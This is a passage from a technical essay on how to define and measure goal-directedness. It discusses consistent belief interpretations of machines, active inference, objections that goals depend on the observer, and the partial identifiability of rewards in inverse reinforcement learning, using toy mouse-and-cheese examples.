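The switch can't track every kind of coin. Suppose someone chooses a coin at the start that lands either heads three times in four or tails three times in four, and the machine detects the result of every flip. After one head, the probability that the coin favours heads is 75%. After two it is 90%, and after three it is 96%. The switch stays up throughout, so one position would have to represent three different beliefs.

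A machine with more states can do better. One of the examples from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor is a counter that stores k, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. An observer can consistently interpret it with

P(the coin favours heads) = 1 / (1 + 3^−k)

because each head multiplies the odds by three and each tail divides them by three.

The condition is very sensitive to noise because it depends only on which changes of state are possible, not how probable they are. Suppose the switch goes to the wrong position once in every thousand reports. The same report can then lead to either position, so both positions must be read as the same belief, and only a trivial interpretation is left. This seems a serious limitation for applying the definition to animals or other physical systems. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, but leave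 these to future work.

The condition is also permissive about inputs that the assigned belief rules out. An observer could take "up" to mean certainty that the coin has two heads, and "down" to mean certainty that it has two tails. When the switch is up, a report of tails has probability zero under the assigned belief, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the next belief should be. The switch can therefore flip to "down", the opposite certainty, and the interpretation still counts as consistent. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor call this the minimal assumption and mention stricter alternatives.

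### Adding actions and rewards

A machine that only updates its beliefs has no goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the definition to machines that act. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent can't see the state directly and has to rely on what its inputs reveal. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must have a consistent interpretation, which now takes into account the effects of its actions, and in every state m

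action in state m = optimal action given the belief ψ(m)

The optimal action is the one with the highest expected discounted reward. Biehl and Virgo propose to call the machine and the POMDP together an agent.

Suppose the switch controls a bet, on heads when it is up and on tails when it is down, and a winning bet earns a reward of 1. When the switch is up, a bet on heads has an expected reward of 0.75 and a bet on tails has an expected reward of 0.25. Even this simple switch therefore meets the definition. Biehl and Virgo construct a more elaborate example from a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978. In this example, a machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and the other if it isn't.

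Orseau and colleagues ask whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanism does, while Biehl and Virgo ask only whether the interpretation is consistent with the mechanism. The observer must therefore already know the mechanism, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. But the assigned beliefs can be false. If the coin sensor breaks and starts reporting at random, the switch still meets their definition, although its MEG for winning bets falls to zero.

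The reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it as an input. Under this approach, the observer therefore has to specify beliefs in addition to a reward function.

### Goals as predictions

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, relaxes the demand for exact beliefs and also expresses goals in a different form. Levine contrasts the utility maximiser with this "active predictor", which has a limited family of beliefs available and adopts the one that comes closest to the exact posterior. It does so by choosing the belief q with the lowest *variational free energy*:

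F(q) = KL(q ‖ exact posterior) − log P(observation)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero only when they are the same. The last term doesn't depend on q, so reducing F brings q closer to the exact posterior. An equivalent formula for F avoids the sum over all hidden states that makes exact updating require so much computation.

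In place of a utility function, the active predictor has a *goal distribution* g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. Being cold is very surprising relative to g, so the creature puts on a coat. More generally, the agent chooses a policy with a low *expected free energy*, which is the sum over time steps of

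E[−log g(x)] − I(z; x)

where x is the observation and z is the hidden state. The expectation measures how surprising the predicted observations would be to someone who expected g. The other term is how much the agent expects the observation to reveal about the hidden state, so a policy gets credit for learning something.

Other accounts arrange the terms differently. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) divides expected free energy into *risk*, the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes, and *ambiguity*, the uncertainty about observations that remains when the hidden state is known. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) adds a term for what the agent learns about its model of the world.

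A well-known objection is that an agent that minimised surprise relative to its own predictions would look for a dark, quiet room and stay there. According to Levine, the standard answers appeal to the goal distribution g and to the credit the agent gets for information. The agent would leave the dark room once it got cold, because its surprise is measured relative to g.

If the agent can observe the state directly, the information term equals the entropy of the outcomes, and the expected free energy reduces to

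KL(predicted outcomes ‖ g)

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) uses this form for MDPs. The form makes the agent match g, which isn't the same as always pursuing the best outcome. Suppose g assigns a probability of 0.8 to getting the cheese and 0.2 to missing it. A mouse that gets the cheese every time has a divergence of ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22 from this goal, while a mouse that gets it 80% of the time has a divergence of zero. By this standard the second mouse behaves perfectly, but MacDermott and colleagues would treat it as an imperfect cheese-seeker with a MEG of 0.19.

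Da Costa and colleagues show that active inference maximises reward if g puts all its probability on the trajectories with the highest reward. But its standard form guarantees the best action in every state only when the agent plans one step ahead. This form scores fixed sequences of actions, but on a slippery floor the best plan is conditional, such as "go right, but go up if you slip". A recursive version called sophisticated inference can find the best actions over any finite number of steps.

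### Utility in another form

Any utility function on a finite set of outcomes can be converted into a goal distribution. Choose a positive number β and let

g(x) = exp(βu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βu(x)), summing over all outcomes

Taking logarithms gives

log g(x) = βu(x) − log Z

Since Z is the same for every outcome, log g is just the utility function multiplied by β and shifted by a constant, which leaves the best policy the same. Conversely, log g is itself a utility function for any g that gives every outcome some probability. (If g(x) is zero, log g(x) is minus infinity, so the agent avoids x at any cost.) For example:

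| Outcome | Utility | g with β = 1 | log g with β = 1 | g with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.950 |
| Water | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.047 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.002 |

The values of log g differ by 1 from row to row, just as the utilities do. A larger β concentrates g on the best outcome. This concentration affects an agent that tries to match g, but not one that only maximises the expected value of log g. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) accordingly notes that active inference without its information term reduces to maximising expected utility.

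Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, prove that the logarithm is the only function that will do, given some natural requirements. More probable events must have higher rewards, and rewards must add up, so that the reward for coffee and a croissant is the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given the coffee. The only rewards that satisfy these requirements are positive multiples of log P. They also give the conversion from utilities to probabilities, which extends to infinitely many outcomes as long as Z is finite. (It isn't finite if, say, infinitely many outcomes are equally good.)

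A goal distribution over all outcomes therefore carries as much information as a full utility function. For the mouse with ten moves, g would need just over a million probabilities, one for each number in the utility function. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), someone generally has to specify preferences such as g in advance, because these agents can't learn what they should do.

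A goal distribution carries less information when it covers only part of each outcome. Levine's g covers single observations, and the corresponding utility of a whole history is the sum of log g over its steps. If the observations are the squares the mouse visits, this sum depends on how often the mouse visits each square but not on the order, so it can't express a preference for drinking before eating.

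The distribution may also cover only a few variables, as it does for the creature that cares about its temperature. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) allows this. If the agent has no preference about a variable, the paper sets the preferred distribution for that variable equal to the predicted one, so the variable adds nothing to risk.

Leaving a variable out of g is different from giving its values equal probability. Suppose a cat is asleep on the middle square and the mouse can choose whether to wake it. If g leaves out the cat, the mouse's score is the same either way. If g gives "asleep" and "awake" a probability of ½ each, letting the cat sleep with certainty adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the divergence, and the mouse does best by waking the cat half the time. Equal probabilities are therefore a poor way to express indifference in this form of active inference.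 Leaving out the cat expresses it, but is as ambiguous as a zero in a sparse reward.

### One machine, many interpretations

Knowing exactly how a machine works doesn't determine its beliefs or its goal. Under the interpretation above, the betting switch believes its sensor is reliable, and its goal is to win. An observer could instead suppose that the sensor is wrong three times in four and that a losing bet earns the reward. "Up" then means a 75% belief that the coin shows tails, and betting on heads is the best way to lose. This interpretation is also consistent, and the switch's actions are still optimal.

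Two interpretations of the same machine can also attribute different expectations to it. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor describe a counter that stores the numbers of heads and tails separately. Under one interpretation, the counter initially treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The earlier interpretation, with only two possible biases, also fits, because the difference k can be calculated from the two stored numbers. After three heads and one tail, the counter expects another head with a probability of 67% under the first interpretation and 70% under the second, and nothing in its workings favours either figure.

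McGregor and colleagues, who work from behaviour alone, regard this freedom as a strength because it captures the idea that an observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance and can take it in more than one way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the observer's choice of interpretation isn't arbitrary, because the patterns in the system that make it possible are real.

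Their theorem shows that such interpretations apply widely. Suppose an observer decides that a thermostat's job is to keep a room between 19°C and 25°C, and the thermostat succeeds from some set of starting conditions. For each internal state of the thermostat, the observer can list the room states from which the thermostat will keep succeeding, and treat that list as what the thermostat believes possible. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently, and that the same construction works for any system that succeeds at such a task, including a doorstop, which has one internal state and so a single belief that never changes.

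Virgo and colleagues reply that the doorstop's model is trivial. A detective's beliefs change in complicated ways as clues come in, so we should expect the interpretation to reflect what the detective really knows. This is a reasonable way to exclude doorstops, but it doesn't help with the switch because, under both interpretations, its beliefs change with every report. They suggest that numerical scores might rank interpretations, but they don't propose one. Preferring the simpler interpretation probably wouldn't settle the case of the switch, because "trusts the sensor and wants to win" is about as long as "distrusts the sensor and wants to lose".

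Information from outside the machine might show which interpretation is right. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor mention a device designer's intentions and the effects of natural selection. An observer who tests the sensor and finds it right three times in four could also reject the second interpretation, but only by assuming that the switch's beliefs about its sensor are accurate.

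## The objection that goals depend on the observer

An observer can describe the betting switch as trying to win or as trying to lose, and nothing about how it works favours either description. Rajcic and Søgaard think that goals in general depend on the observer in this way. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

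Their argument starts from the intentional stance. If a goal is just an explanation that helps someone predict behaviour, several different goals can be equally correct, as long as each predicts well in its own context. But talk of measurement suggests that a goal is a quantity inside the system, already there to be found, which is the view the intentional stance was supposed to replace. They think looking inside the system doesn't help, and they separately criticise classifiers trained on a model's internals.

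Some results from the earlier sections support the objection better than its proponents' own examples do. A falling stone's MEG can be very high or zero, depending on how many moves the investigator supposes it could make. The triangle that turned from one balloon to another is almost certainly an agent or almost certainly a device, depending on whether the observer allows goals to change.

Measured goal-directedness also depends on the form of the reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, discuss a theorem from 2021 about reward functions that depend only on the latest step. In any finite environment, there is some way of dividing policies into good and bad that no such function can reproduce. Suppose a mouse passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right door, and the good policies are those that use the same side twice. Rewards on individual doors can't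 capture this, because the second room's left door would have to be worth more than its right door for left-left to beat left-right, but less for right-right to beat right-left. A mouse that picks a side at random and sticks to it therefore has a MEG of zero for every reward on individual doors, but 0.69 if the investigator records whether the sides matched.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that an observer has to choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables to use, which goals count as meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For instance, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C can look like one whose goal is 20°C. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a reference frame to future work.

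### Goals out of reach

Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse wandering around a grid that contains no cheese. Every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

This would be a serious problem for a definition based only on whether behaviour was optimal, but MEG is zero for any goal that the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, and that MacDermott and colleagues have therefore shown only that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese.

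The rejoinder fails because a score of zero always means that the goal predicts behaviour no better than random guessing. All behaviours are equally goal-directed here only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed at all. The rejoinder would have some force against a score divided by the highest value attainable for the same goal, since that score would be 0/0, which is undefined.

The agent-or-device test is more vulnerable to this objection. A goal that no move affects gives every move a probability of ¼, so it is equivalent to random movement. Orseau and colleagues included no such goal, and their test gave 100 random moves a posterior probability of 8% for "agent". Adding one as a fifth goal with equal weight would raise this to about 80%. With their formula as printed, the figure would stay near 10%, because the formula reserves some probability for mistakes even where no move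 can be a mistake. The simplest remedy is to leave out goals that the system can't affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that MEG may already handle this case, and use it mainly to lead up to the next one, in which a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The theorem behind the zero score applies when the system's decisions have no causal path to the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the theorem covers the black hole depends on how one formalises the example, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states along the way.

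They are right that the theorem, as stated, may not apply. But its proof requires only that all policies have the same expected utility, so the mouse still scores zero if all that matters is ending up in the hole. If the mouse prefers to get there quickly and always takes the shorter way, it scores 0.69. It is reasonable for the scores to differ because "reach the hole" and "reach the hole quickly" are different goals.

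### This cheese, any cheese or any food

It is harder to say exactly what a mouse wants when it runs to a piece of cheddar. It might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Rajcic and Søgaard ask more generally how an investigator can distinguish a goal described by n conditions from one with those conditions plus another.

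In a corridor with cheddar at one end and nothing at the other, these goals predict the same behaviour, so no number of runs can separate them. In the agent-or-device test, their relative probabilities would stay at whatever the prior said. The investigator has to change what the corridor offers:

| Choice | Wants cheddar | Wants any cheese | Wants any food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar or nothing | Cheddar | Cheddar | Cheddar |
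| Cheddar or brie | Cheddar | Either | Either |
| Cheddar or bread | Cheddar | Cheddar | Either |

Psychologists run experiments like this on real animals. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits across psychiatric disorders* describes one by Balleine and Dickinson, who trained rats to perform one action for one food and another action for a different food. They then gave the rats a long time to eat one of the foods. When the rats next chose between the actions, neither produced any food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new during the test. They clearly preferred the action that had earned the food they hadn't just eaten. A rat that wanted only to relieve its hunger would have had no reason to prefer either action.

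*Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* uses another design. Mice get an hour with either the pellets they worked for in training or their usual grain, and the other food on the second day. They can fill up on both days, so a difference in how much they press the lever reflects the value of the pellets, not general hunger.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes up Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism and tests whether an agent wants a key for its own sake. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The description "wants the key only to open the door" therefore fits this agent well but not perfectly.

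Each experiment rules out some descriptions, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests will identify a single goal, because there is always another condition to add. Some of the differences between the remaining descriptions don't matter, though. Abel and Ho compare them to the difference between "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" and "The neighbour's cat was chased by Rex". Similarly, two utility functions that rank all the options the same way express the same goal.

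Granularity is also a bigger problem for identifying a system's goal than for deciding whether it has one. Suppose an observer splits the goal "cheese", with a prior of ¼, into "cheddar" and "any cheese", with priors of ⅛ each. The probability of "agent" stays the same on any path where the two new goals agree. MEG is less robust, because an investigator who records only whether the mouse gets cheese will miss a consistent preference for cheddar over brie.

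### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice smell the same cheese, observe each other's decisions and move simultaneously. Each decision influences the other, so the diagram contains a loop, which a causal Bayesian network doesn't allow.

The example is impossible if taken literally, because neither mouse can react to a choice the other is making at the same moment. If each mouse instead reacts to the other's previous move, all the arrows run forward in time and there is no loop. An investigator can then calculate MEG for one mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings.

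More seriously, the meaning of a move depends on how the other mouse will respond. As Rajcic and Søgaard point out, a mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may just be bad at picking up the scent. Suppose mouse A takes a first step, mouse B sees it and commits to one end of the corridor, and then A runs to an end. A gets 1 for having the cheese to itself, ½ for sharing it and 0 for missing it. A steps away from the cheese, then runs to it.

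| What B does | A's MEG |
|---|---|
| Goes the way A first stepped | 1.39 |
| Ignores A | 0.69 |
| Goes the opposite way | 0.04 |

A behaves the same way in all three rows. The bluff is the best plan if B falls for it and a poor one if B sees through it. An investigator can watch what B does, but A may be wrong about B. If A expects B to follow and B does the opposite, A's plan makes sense given A's beliefs but scores only 0.04. To give A credit for the plan, the investigator needs to know what A believes about B, which may include what A thinks B believes about A, and so on.

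Game theory offers ways to shorten this calculation, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that these methods require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what they know, and that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They also note that people don't seem to reason beyond two or three levels in this way, which suggests that a short calculation might often be good enough. Even if a long calculation is needed, that doesn't make the quantity subjective. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

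They propose studying agents in simulations instead, looking for features such as persistence without first specifying a goal. This could be useful, but it still depends on an observer, who has to decide what counts as persistence.

### Patterns that anyone can bet on

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency depends on a frame of reference, it is a property of the perspective and can't be an objective feature of the system. This seems too quick. Investigators who agree on the variables and the utility function will all give 0.19 to the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time and zero to the mouse that moves at random. The difference between the scores comes from the mice. A car's speed is also relative to a frame of reference, but it isn't a matter of opinion. (Physicists do have a rule for converting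 speeds between frames, and nobody has one for measures of goal-directedness.)

Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real, and more than a way of looking at things, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, listing 900 black or white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots form black and white bars, with a quarter of the dots flipped at random, a good code needs only about 730 bits plus a short description of the bars.

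MEG is close to a measure of how much an observer can shorten a record of behavior by assuming a goal. If a mouse goes toward the cheese in 80% of runs, its score is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, per run. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese can therefore record a thousand runs in about 722 bits instead of 1,000, and the saving soon exceeds the bits needed to describe the goal. This shows that the score depends on a pattern in the mouse's behavior and not only on the observer, although the pattern could be a simple rule instead of a goal.

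Dennett also explains how two people can see different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both can get rich by betting on what comes next if they set their odds to match the errors they expect. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the elaborate patterns astrologers see, but not by betting on them.

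Dennett concedes that two interpretations of a person could both predict well over the long run, yet attribute different beliefs and desires and disagree about some momentous choices. He thinks there might be no deeper fact that settles which is right, in which case the choice would be up to the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard could reasonably say that this was their point. But Dennett's argument still rules out most interpretations, because anyone who bet on their predictions would lose money.

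Orseau and colleagues likewise call their question observer-relative, but they state the observer's assumptions as explicit priors, so those assumptions can be scored. For example, two observers of the triangle that changed balloons both start from even odds between agent and device. The one who allows for changes of goal has a negative log likelihood of 31.0 for the whole path, and the one who doesn't has 65.2. They disagree about whether the triangle is an agent, but the first predicted its path better, giving it a probability about 700 trillion times higher.

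Differences in observers' priors matter much less. An observer who gives "agent" a prior of 1% loses at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, relative to one who was sure of it from the start, however long the path is. This bound doesn't help if an observer has left the right goal or device off the list.

Scoring is fair only if observers commit to a utility function before they see the behavior it will be scored on, which rules out Shah's copying function. MEG does not meet this condition because it picks the best utility function after seeing the policy, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right in that respect that it measures fit. An investigator could fix this by choosing the function using some of the situations and scoring it on the others.

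### What would settle the dispute

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because rival interpretations, unlike the two scales, can make different predictions. If different measures of goal-directedness were related in the way temperature scales are, Rajcic and Søgaard's objection would mostly fail.

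Researchers could test this objection by giving several teams the same collection of systems, including trained agents, simple reflexes and random movers. Each team would choose its own variables, goals, devices and priors, then rank the systems and predict what they would do after a change, such as moving the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. Similar rankings from teams with very different assumptions would be good evidence that the measures track something in the systems, but the predictions would also have to succeed, because people can agree on something false.

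The measures disagree about the falling stone. MEG gives it the highest possible score, the agent-or-device test gives it 50% when the devices are four simple rules, and Kosoy's measure gives it close to zero. This isn't strong evidence for Rajcic and Søgaard's view, because MEG compares the goal only with random movement, while the other two also compare it with the rule "always go down". The evidence would be much stronger if teams that considered the same alternatives and predicted new behaviour equally well still disagreed about which systems had goals.

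## Whether it matters that many rewards fit the same behaviour

Teams that agreed about which systems have goals could still disagree about what those goals are, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Researchers call the reward function *partially identifiable* because the data narrow it down only to a set of candidates. The problem is older than inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the cost function that a controller is minimising.

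Much of the ambiguity comes from different reward functions that express the same goal. The rest is between different goals, and whether it matters depends on what the investigator wants to know.

### The set of rewards that fit

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that the rewards consistent with perfectly optimal behaviour are the solutions to a list of linear inequalities. In the form given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

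(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, P_a contains those for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state when the agent follows the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

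Take a corridor of three squares, called start, middle and end. At the start the mouse can wait or go forward, and in the middle it can wait, go forward or go back. It walks straight to the end and rests there for good. With γ = 0.9, the inequalities reduce to

R(middle) ≤ R(end)

R(start) ≤ 0.1 × R(middle) + 0.9 × R(end)

A mouse that cares only about the end satisfies both conditions. So does a mouse with rewards of 0.5 at the start, 0 in the middle and 1 at the end, which crosses the middle even though it likes the start better. A mouse that likes all three squares equally also satisfies them.

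Xu and Rivera's score depends on the size of this set. If we draw the three rewards at random between −1 and 1, they satisfy both inequalities 31.7% of the time. A random choice among the corridor's six deterministic policies picks this one 16.7% of the time, so the score is 31.7 / 16.7 = 1.9. Having many rewards fit the behaviour makes the right one harder to identify, but under this measure it is evidence that the mouse has a goal.

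### One goal written two ways

Now suppose that reaching the end earns a reward of 1 and finishes the episode, and that no other move earns anything. The middle is then worth 1 and the start 0.9. *Potential shaping* takes any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward function looks very different if we use the optimal values as the potential (1 for the middle, 0.9 for the start and 0 for the end).

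| Move | Sparse reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| Middle to end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Wait in the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

The sparse reward is positive when the mouse arrives, while the shaped one is zero when it arrives and negative when it delays. Yet the two totals differ by 0.9 on every walk from the start. Going straight to the end is worth 0.9 under the sparse reward and 0 under the shaped one. Waiting once on the way is worth 0.81 and −0.09, and waiting at the start forever is worth 0 and −0.9. The difference is constant because the potential added at each step cancels against the potential subtracted at the next, leaving only the starting potential.

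As utility functions over whole histories, the two rewards differ only by a constant. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two reward functions give the same preferences between gambles over trajectories from the same starting state exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive rescaling. So if a goal is a set of preferences over histories, shaping doesn't change the goal, at least while the discount factor stays the same. Adding a constant to the utility doesn't change the MEG score, so both rewards get the same score.

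No amount of behaviour in this corridor can favour one reward over the other. In the middle of the corridor, a soft-optimal mouse with α = 10 goes forward 66% of the time, waits 24% of the time and goes back 10% of the time under either reward. Because the likelihoods are equal, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two rewards at their prior value. An observer who initially thinks the sparse reward is ten times as probable as the other will still think so however many walks they watch.

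The shaped reward is also closely related to Shah's copying function. Each penalty equals the value lost by not making the best move, so you have to work out the best moves before you can write the list of penalties. In a fixed environment, "it wants to reach the end" and "it wants to make the moves that lead there" describe the same preferences, even though the second looks like a parody of a goal. The only reason to favour the first description is that it is shorter or easier to understand.

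### What different kinds of behaviour reveal

Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals the least about the reward. Under Skalse and Abate's theorem for this case, we can assign any values to the states, as long as the best actions attain those values exactly and all other actions fall short, by however much we choose. In the shaped version of the corridor, we could raise the penalty for waiting in the middle from 0.1 to 5, and a perfect mouse would still walk straight to the end. So we can't tell from its behaviour whether it would rather wait in the middle or at the start. According to Skalse and Abate, this kind of ambiguity exists in every world except one with a single state and two actions.

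Even that result assumes that the investigator sees every action the agent considers best. If a mouse on the three-by-three grid always takes the same one of the six shortest routes to the cheese, its behaviour doesn't show that the other five are just as good, so the data don't even determine which policies are optimal.

Soft-optimal behaviour is more informative because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. A mouse facing a fine of 5 would practically never wait in the middle, whereas with a fine of 0.1 it does so about a quarter of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that soft-optimal behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. For example, suppose "up" works nine times in ten on a slippery floor. A reward of 1 for going up and 0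 for slipping averages 0.9, as does a reward of 0 for going up and 9 for slipping, so the mouse behaves identically under both.

Maximum causal entropy behaviour, which uses the softened values of Ziebart and colleagues, leaves exactly the same two ambiguities. Neither affects how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the investigator observed the behaviour, so any reward that fits the behaviour can be used to predict the agent or compare policies there. This conclusion depends on having the right behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate prove that it can fail if the transition rule or the discount factor changes even slightly.

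Cao and colleagues describe the set for maximum causal entropy behaviour in a single formula, with rewards that depend on the state and action:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(next state)]

The number λ controls how random the agent is, and v can be any function of the state. Each v gives exactly one such reward, for which v is the agent's softened value function. Setting v to zero everywhere leaves λ log π(a | s), which copies the policy much as Shah's function does. Some freedom has to remain because there are more rewards to find than the policy can determine. On the nine-square grid with four actions, there are 36 rewards, but the policy supplies only 27 independent numbers, three per square, because the probabilities on each square must add up to 1. That leaves nine free numbers, one for each square.

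Later work restates this result in other settings. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives it for continuous states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that dynamic discrete choice, a standard model in economics, leads to the same choice probabilities. Economists instead attribute the randomness to unobserved shocks to each option's value, but they face the same problem when they try to recover what people want.

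### More environments

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. *Representational* ambiguity covers differences in units, such as rescaling or adding a constant, and the constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. *Experimental* ambiguity covers everything else that a given experiment doesn't distinguish. They argue that the first part is mostly superficial and that a well-chosen series of experiments can remove the second.

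Shehab and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves from A to B, either because it likes B (rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B) or because it dislikes A (rewards of −1 and 0). If A and B are the only places, these rewards differ only by a constant, so there is no difference in goals to discover. If there is a third place, C, the two explanations predict different choices. An agent that likes B will choose it over C, while one that merely dislikes A will be indifferent between them.

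If investigators can build any environment they like on a fixed set of states, the number of experiments they need grows only logarithmically. For example, they can set the value of the best square at 1 and the worst at 0, then offer the mouse a choice between living on a third square for certain and a gamble that puts it on the best square with probability p and on the worst square otherwise. If the third square is worth 0.4, the mouse takes the gamble whenever p is above 0.4. Each choice can halve the range of possible values, so ten choices can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Amin and Singh show that when investigators must pick from a fixed list of environments, repeatedly choosing the most informative one comes close to the best possible result.

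No experiment can rule out a constant reward. Amin and Singh therefore require their method to find the right reward only if the agent has a non-constant one, and let it return anything otherwise. This is reasonable for finding out which goal an agent has, but the method can't establish that the agent has a goal. The tests for goal-directedness avoid this problem by assuming that an agent with a constant reward acts at random.

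Soft-optimal behaviour in two environments is usually enough to identify the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this works for two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition rules, provided that the environments differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

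The corridor shows how this works. Suppose a mouse can wait on any square, and we observe it with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Let Φ be the potential for the first and Ψ the potential for the second. Shaping changes the reward for waiting on s by −0.1Φ(s) in the first case and by −0.5Ψ(s) in the second. These must match, so Ψ is a fifth of Φ. For a move from s to s′ we then need

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0.1Φ(s′) − 0.2Φ(s)

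which simplifies to Φ(s′) = Φ(s). The potential has to be the same on every square, and a constant potential only adds a constant to every reward.

An impatient mouse would behave very differently under the two rewards. With a discount factor of 0.5, α = 10 and the sparse reward, it goes forward from the middle 99% of the time, because waiting halves the value of the prize. With the shaped reward from the table, it still goes forward only 66% of the time, because the penalty for waiting hasn't changed. A perfectly optimal mouse would go forward every time with either reward, so its behaviour wouldn't show which one it had.

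Experimenters can't set a mouse's discount factor directly, but they can imitate a lower one by ending trials at random. If a trial has a 4 in 9 chance of ending after each move, and the mouse has learned this, a discount factor of 0.9 becomes an effective 0.5. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers the case where two experts share an environment and differ only in their discount factors, and also considers three environments.

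A deadline can also help to identify the reward. On its last move, an agent cares only about the immediate reward and any final reward it receives at the end. Its earlier moves also reflect what it expects to gain later, so the way its behaviour changes as the deadline approaches helps to separate immediate reward from expected later gains. Cao and colleagues prove that in many worlds this behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, as long as the reward doesn't change over time and the investigator knows the final reward. In the corridor, where the mouse can wait at the start and reach the end in two moves, a deadline of three moves is long enough to do this.

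These theorems assume perfect knowledge of the policies, and the answer can be very sensitive to errors in that knowledge. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the last step of the corridor calculation multiplies the difference between Φ(s′) and Φ(s) by 0.8. With 0.9 and 0.89, it multiplies the difference by only 0.09, so an error of the same size in the measured behaviour affects the answer about nine times as much. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that investigators need environments that differ enough to give stable answers.

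### Priors that pick one reward

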